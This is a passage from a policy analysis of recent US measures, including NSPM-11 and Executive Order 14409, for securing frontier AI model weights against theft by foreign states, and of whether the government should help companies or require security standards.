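The last two kinds of help are more immediate. The agencies may help improve the physical and cyber security of data centers, which could include those of cloud companies that store a developer's weights. They may also provide technical support like that given to defense contractors. The NSA already offers contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning internet-facing systems for flaws. These services would not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, but they help close easy ways in, such as unpatched servers. AI companies with defense contracts may already be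 eligible for them, so this support is more useful to companies without such contracts.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 entirely, which also ended the policy of helping universities and civil society, the instruction to look for weak points in the supply chain, and the instruction on foreign investment. The committee that reviews foreign investment can still consider the risks of such investment under its general powers. Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, which is a different task from watching for foreign attempts to steal American AI. A classified annex, due in September 2026, may fill some of these gaps.

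A company that declines a partnership faces no stated penalty. Crowell's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policies. But those policies concern how the government adopts and controls AI, so a company should not lose its contracts solely for refusing help with weight security.

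The partnerships were due by October 3, 2026. Two months later, no agency appears to have announced one. As with the reports under the 2023 order, secrecy may be justified, but it leaves outsiders almost no way to tell whether the government met the deadline. Section 4(c) sets no minimum number of partners or amount of help, so an agreement to send one company occasional warnings might satisfy it.

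The NSA's AI Security Center, which has a central role in the partnerships, is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The *Super Intelligence Security Center* page invites cooperation with industry but describes the center's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. Section 4(c) has no such limit, so a developer that sells nothing to the military could also ask for help. Its weights might be just as attractive to a foreign state.

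### Executive Order 14409: whose copy does it protect?

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine powerful models before release. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a threshold based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to other trusted partners.

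The access must come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and limits on use and disclosure. These safeguards protect against theft of what a company shares with the government, but the order doesn't address how the company protects its own copies. If the NSA found that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at hacking, it would know that the model was worth stealing, but the order wouldn't lead it to check the servers where the developer kept the weights. The NSA could offer the developer a partnership under NSPM-11, which the developer could decline.

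The order also leaves open what "access" means. If government testers send queries to the company's servers, the weights stay there and the main risk is a leak of information about the model. If the NSA wants to run the model on a classified network, it needs a copy of the weights. That creates another copy that could be stolen, though it would probably be better guarded than the original.

Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models. A rule requiring companies to secure their weights would not necessarily be a licensing rule, but the government would have to find the authority for it elsewhere.

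The order may also help indirectly. It created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate to find and fix software flaws. Weight thieves exploit the same flaws as other hackers, so an AI company benefits when someone fixes the software it uses.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary access in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) called the measures the White House was working on with companies "secret". Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework could include terms on how developers protect their own weights, but the order didn't call for any.

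The secrecy also makes it hard to know how voluntary the cooperation is. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) described an NSA effort connected with fears about encryption as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". That effort aims to slow AI down, not to protect weights. But a company that depends on the NSA's goodwill in one area may struggle to refuse the agency's help in another, even if the published texts allow it to refuse.

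## Whether the government should help more, or require more

The case for government help rests on four claims: capable states want the weights and could take them, a stolen copy would do real damage, companies can't hold off a state alone, and help that companies can refuse is enough. The first three claims equally support requiring companies to secure the weights, so the choice between helping and requiring depends mostly on the fourth.

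### Do foreign states want the weights, and could they take them?

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief before the 2025 AI Action Plan, notes that Chinese hackers had already broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies. It argues that a stolen model would give Chinese developers the results of billions of dollars of American investment. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, wrote that AI labs are "not currently equipped to protect their model weights" from such rivals. Bullock took this from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, so it isn't independent evidence. Companies' own admissions are stronger evidence. Anthropic, for example, excludes well-equipped state attackers from the threats it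 says its protections can stop.

The weak point in the argument is that nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights. The known cases involve other secrets. In 2023, a breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how the company designed its AI, according to The Cipher Brief. In the best-known prosecution, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Ding took documents about chips and data-center software. Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. This method would not work for terabytes of weights.

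Two incidents happened inside frontier AI companies in October 2026. In one, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a conference-room television, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations or trying to, a different crime from theft, and did not explain in their complaint what the recordings were for. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

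The other incident was an intrusion into Anthropic by Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency. According to Yildirim's *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026), Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to breach its own software. It also said that they never touched model weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting.

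Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic has an interest in playing it down. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought that the problem was significant and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Although the intrusion doesn't show that Cathedral could have reached the weights, a foreign intelligence service could use salary records and private messages to pick out an employee to bribe or blackmail, and it would have months to do so.

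How much comfort should anyone take from the lack of a confirmed theft? Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet, and the government may classify what it knows. Suppose someone puts the chance of a past theft at 20% before looking at the public record, and thinks that a theft would have become public 30% of the time. The absence of any report then lowers the estimate to only about 15%:

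0.20 × 0.70 ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.149

If thefts became public 90% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2%. How often they become public depends on who the thief is. If a foreign company sold access to a stolen Claude, users might well recognize it from its answers. An intelligence service that gave a copy only to its own hackers could keep it secret much longer.

### Would a stolen copy matter?

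Some people in the industry doubt that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need unusual protection. Mitch and colleagues quote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling fears of such dangers "preposterously ridiculous". On this view, theft is a commercial loss for the owner, and the government has no special reason to be concerned.

Open-weight advocates have a different objection, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made in a July 2024 essay. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and would get closed models anyway, so closing them would mostly disadvantage American startups and universities. Even if he is right that secrecy would eventually fail, an adversary that steals a model a year after its release benefits less than one that can download it for free on the first day.

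Distillation and open-weight models give rivals much of what they would get from theft, at less risk. The value of stealing a model therefore depends on how far ahead it is of what rivals can get by those means. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack, the best open-weight model matched a closed one released less than seven months earlier. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates that companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones early that year. Adding the two gaps puts a stolen undisclosed model up to nine months ahead of an open-weight one. That lead may have grown since then. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than any they have released.

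The America First Policy Institute points out that a state that stole an undisclosed model could attack with better tools than the US government and industry have for defense. If the government had never seen the model, it would not know what to prepare for. Distillation can't give a rival the same advantage, because outsiders can't query an undisclosed model.

The Cipher Brief adds that a thief could distill the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, or use it to speed up research on the next generation. Either would make the benefit outlast the original lead. The article also argues that theft would let Chinese developers get around American controls on chip exports, but this is only partly true, because the thief still needs chips to run the model. A hacking unit with a short list of targets would need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers, so chip controls limit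 the commercial use of a stolen model more than its use for espionage.

### Could companies manage without the government?

A leading argument against government involvement, as Mitch and colleagues present it, is that frontier developers are rich, employ skilled security staff and have every reason to protect their most valuable property. This makes free help look like a subsidy to firms that don't need one. OpenAI's handling of the recording device partly supports the argument. The company found the device and identified the engineer, with help from its own models, before calling the FBI.

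The counterargument is that a company considers only its own losses when deciding what to spend on security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a new security measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The measure is worth $1.1 billion to the company and the public together, but the company won't buy it because its own share of that benefit is only $100 million. These figures are invented, but regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used the same reasoning. It explains why a rich company might spend too little, but it supports a security requirement at least as well as it supports free help.

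The better argument for help is that the government has things companies can't buy, such as intelligence about attackers. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for faster security clearances so that its staff could receive classified warnings. But some people Mitch and colleagues interviewed said that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency. They mention the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, as one candidate but think the NSA or CISA might handle intelligence better. NSPM-11 spread the work across several agencies.

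Government testers can also copy the methods of foreign intelligence services, which they know from classified reports, and they can test for longer. CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while commercial tests usually last two or three. But staff are scarce, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025.

Companies may also fear what the government will do with the results. According to the America First Policy Institute, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, reportedly after learning that users could get around their safeguards, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users. That dispute was about misuse rather than theft, but a company deciding whether to let NSA hackers test its network would still have to consider that a flaw they found could lead to an order against it. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting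 with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the testers work, and agreeing beforehand on how the agencies may use the findings. Such an agreement would reduce the government's leverage only as long as officials honored it.

Vetting employees is the most contentious form of help. The government can check names against records of foreign intelligence ties that employers can't see. When it screened workers at chemical plants for links to terrorism, it found at least ten suspects. But AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and a security clearance requires US citizenship. A lighter background check could cover foreign nationals, but the agency that handles clearances would need new legal authority and already has a backlog. Mitch and colleagues also warn that the databases would produce false matches and miss insiders who act carelessly or for money.

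The America First Policy Institute claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all researchers there are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure would mean that nearly every foreign researcher is Chinese, unless the foreign share is well above half. Even a much lower figure would be a problem for companies, since Chinese authorities can pressure citizens whose families live in China. But if a policy drove those researchers away, they could take their knowledge of American training methods to Chinese labs.

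Noncitizens would also have fewer assurances about how the government used their information. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though many noncitizens have the same protections. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, was writing about the government's own use of AI, but its objection applies equally to vetting.

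The government's record on keeping secrets is poor. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people, and a year later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. That record is a good reason not to give agencies copies of the weights or more personal data than they need. It matters little for intelligence warnings, which go from the government to the company. The concern partly applies to test reports, because a list of a company's weaknesses would be almost as useful to a thief as to the company.

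### Is voluntary help enough?

The most thorough comparison of the alternatives is the 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. They reviewed seven American security regimes by their own count, in fields such as nuclear power, electricity, health care and defense contracting, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. From this they developed four options:

- Congress could pass a law requiring developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect and fine them.
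- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers with approved security.
- The industry could set its own standards through a consortium that certifies its members after outside audits.
- Companies could continue to regulate themselves, with government intelligence, testing and vetting for those that want them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
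| Mandatory standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Condition of federal sales | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with voluntary help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. They had too little public data on how well the existing regimes work to say which kind produces the best security. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials declined interviews because the administration was changing. The ratings are not wholly consistent, since the researchers call the burden of industry certification moderate in a longer comparison in the same study.

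The "high" for mandatory standards also needs qualifying. The researchers credit this option with defending against foreign states, but its standards generally aim at SL3 and SL4, which would not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Under their plan for federal sales, models that handle top-secret data would need SL5, which is stricter than the mandate's top tier. The mandate does better overall because it covers every high-risk developer, but that coverage depends on the thresholds. The study's illustrative top tier starts at 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in the 2023 order, and developers of models below it would need only the baseline protections.

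Current federal policy is closest to the fourth option, which RAND rated lowest on security, and nothing in force resembles the first. Section 1513 will move policy toward the second option once the Defense Department finishes its framework. The September 2026 Accord uses outside auditors, as in the third option, but its published terms don't require them to check weight security.

The best historical evidence against relying on voluntary standards comes from the electricity industry. Its main reliability body ran a voluntary program for years, but some companies did not fully follow the standards. The body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. AI has far fewer firms, so they might find it easier to hold each other to voluntary commitments. But they are competing with each other, and a company that cuts its security budget can spend the savings on its next model.

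Mandates have failed too. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose sharply. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the law behind its chemical-plant security program expired in 2023. Enforcing a requirement on AI companies would take a regulator with money and skilled staff, and the government already struggles to keep enough testers.

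Opponents of a mandate also argue that it would slow American companies while Chinese rivals faced no such rules, and that small developers could not afford to comply. A more immediate problem is the lack of agreed standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 protections from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and found no detailed standard for several of them, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights. Congress could instead require a result, such as keeping the weights from a skilled state attacker, and let each company decide how to achieve it. Checking compliance would then require attacking the company's defenses, and the government has the testers who best know how such an attacker works. This kind of mandate would therefore depend on some of the help that agencies now offer voluntarily.

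Some companies might welcome common rules. Anthropic's 2025 submission asked the government to develop security standards, and the company's current policy makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. A requirement that bound every US frontier developer would remove the fear of falling behind American rivals, but not the fear of falling behind Chinese ones.

The America First Policy Institute praises the administration's AI policy but would go further. It proposes requiring top companies to give agencies access to their undisclosed models. It also proposes regular reporting, compulsory or voluntary, on what those models can do and on weaknesses in the systems that run them. Compulsory reports would cover models that section 1513 misses and would come before a theft. But like the reports under the 2023 order, they would not require companies to fix anything.

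A stricter view is that a company should not build a model it cannot protect. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its security fell behind its models' abilities. Under RAND's mandatory option, the regulator could halt a company's training until it fixed critical flaws. It is hard to decide how much security to require. If a company had to be able to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, no one could train a dangerous model before 2028 or 2029, the target date for SL5. Supporters would accept the delay because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Opponents reply that Chinese developers would keep training models, and that a pause by the most careful American company alone would leave the frontier to firms with weaker security.
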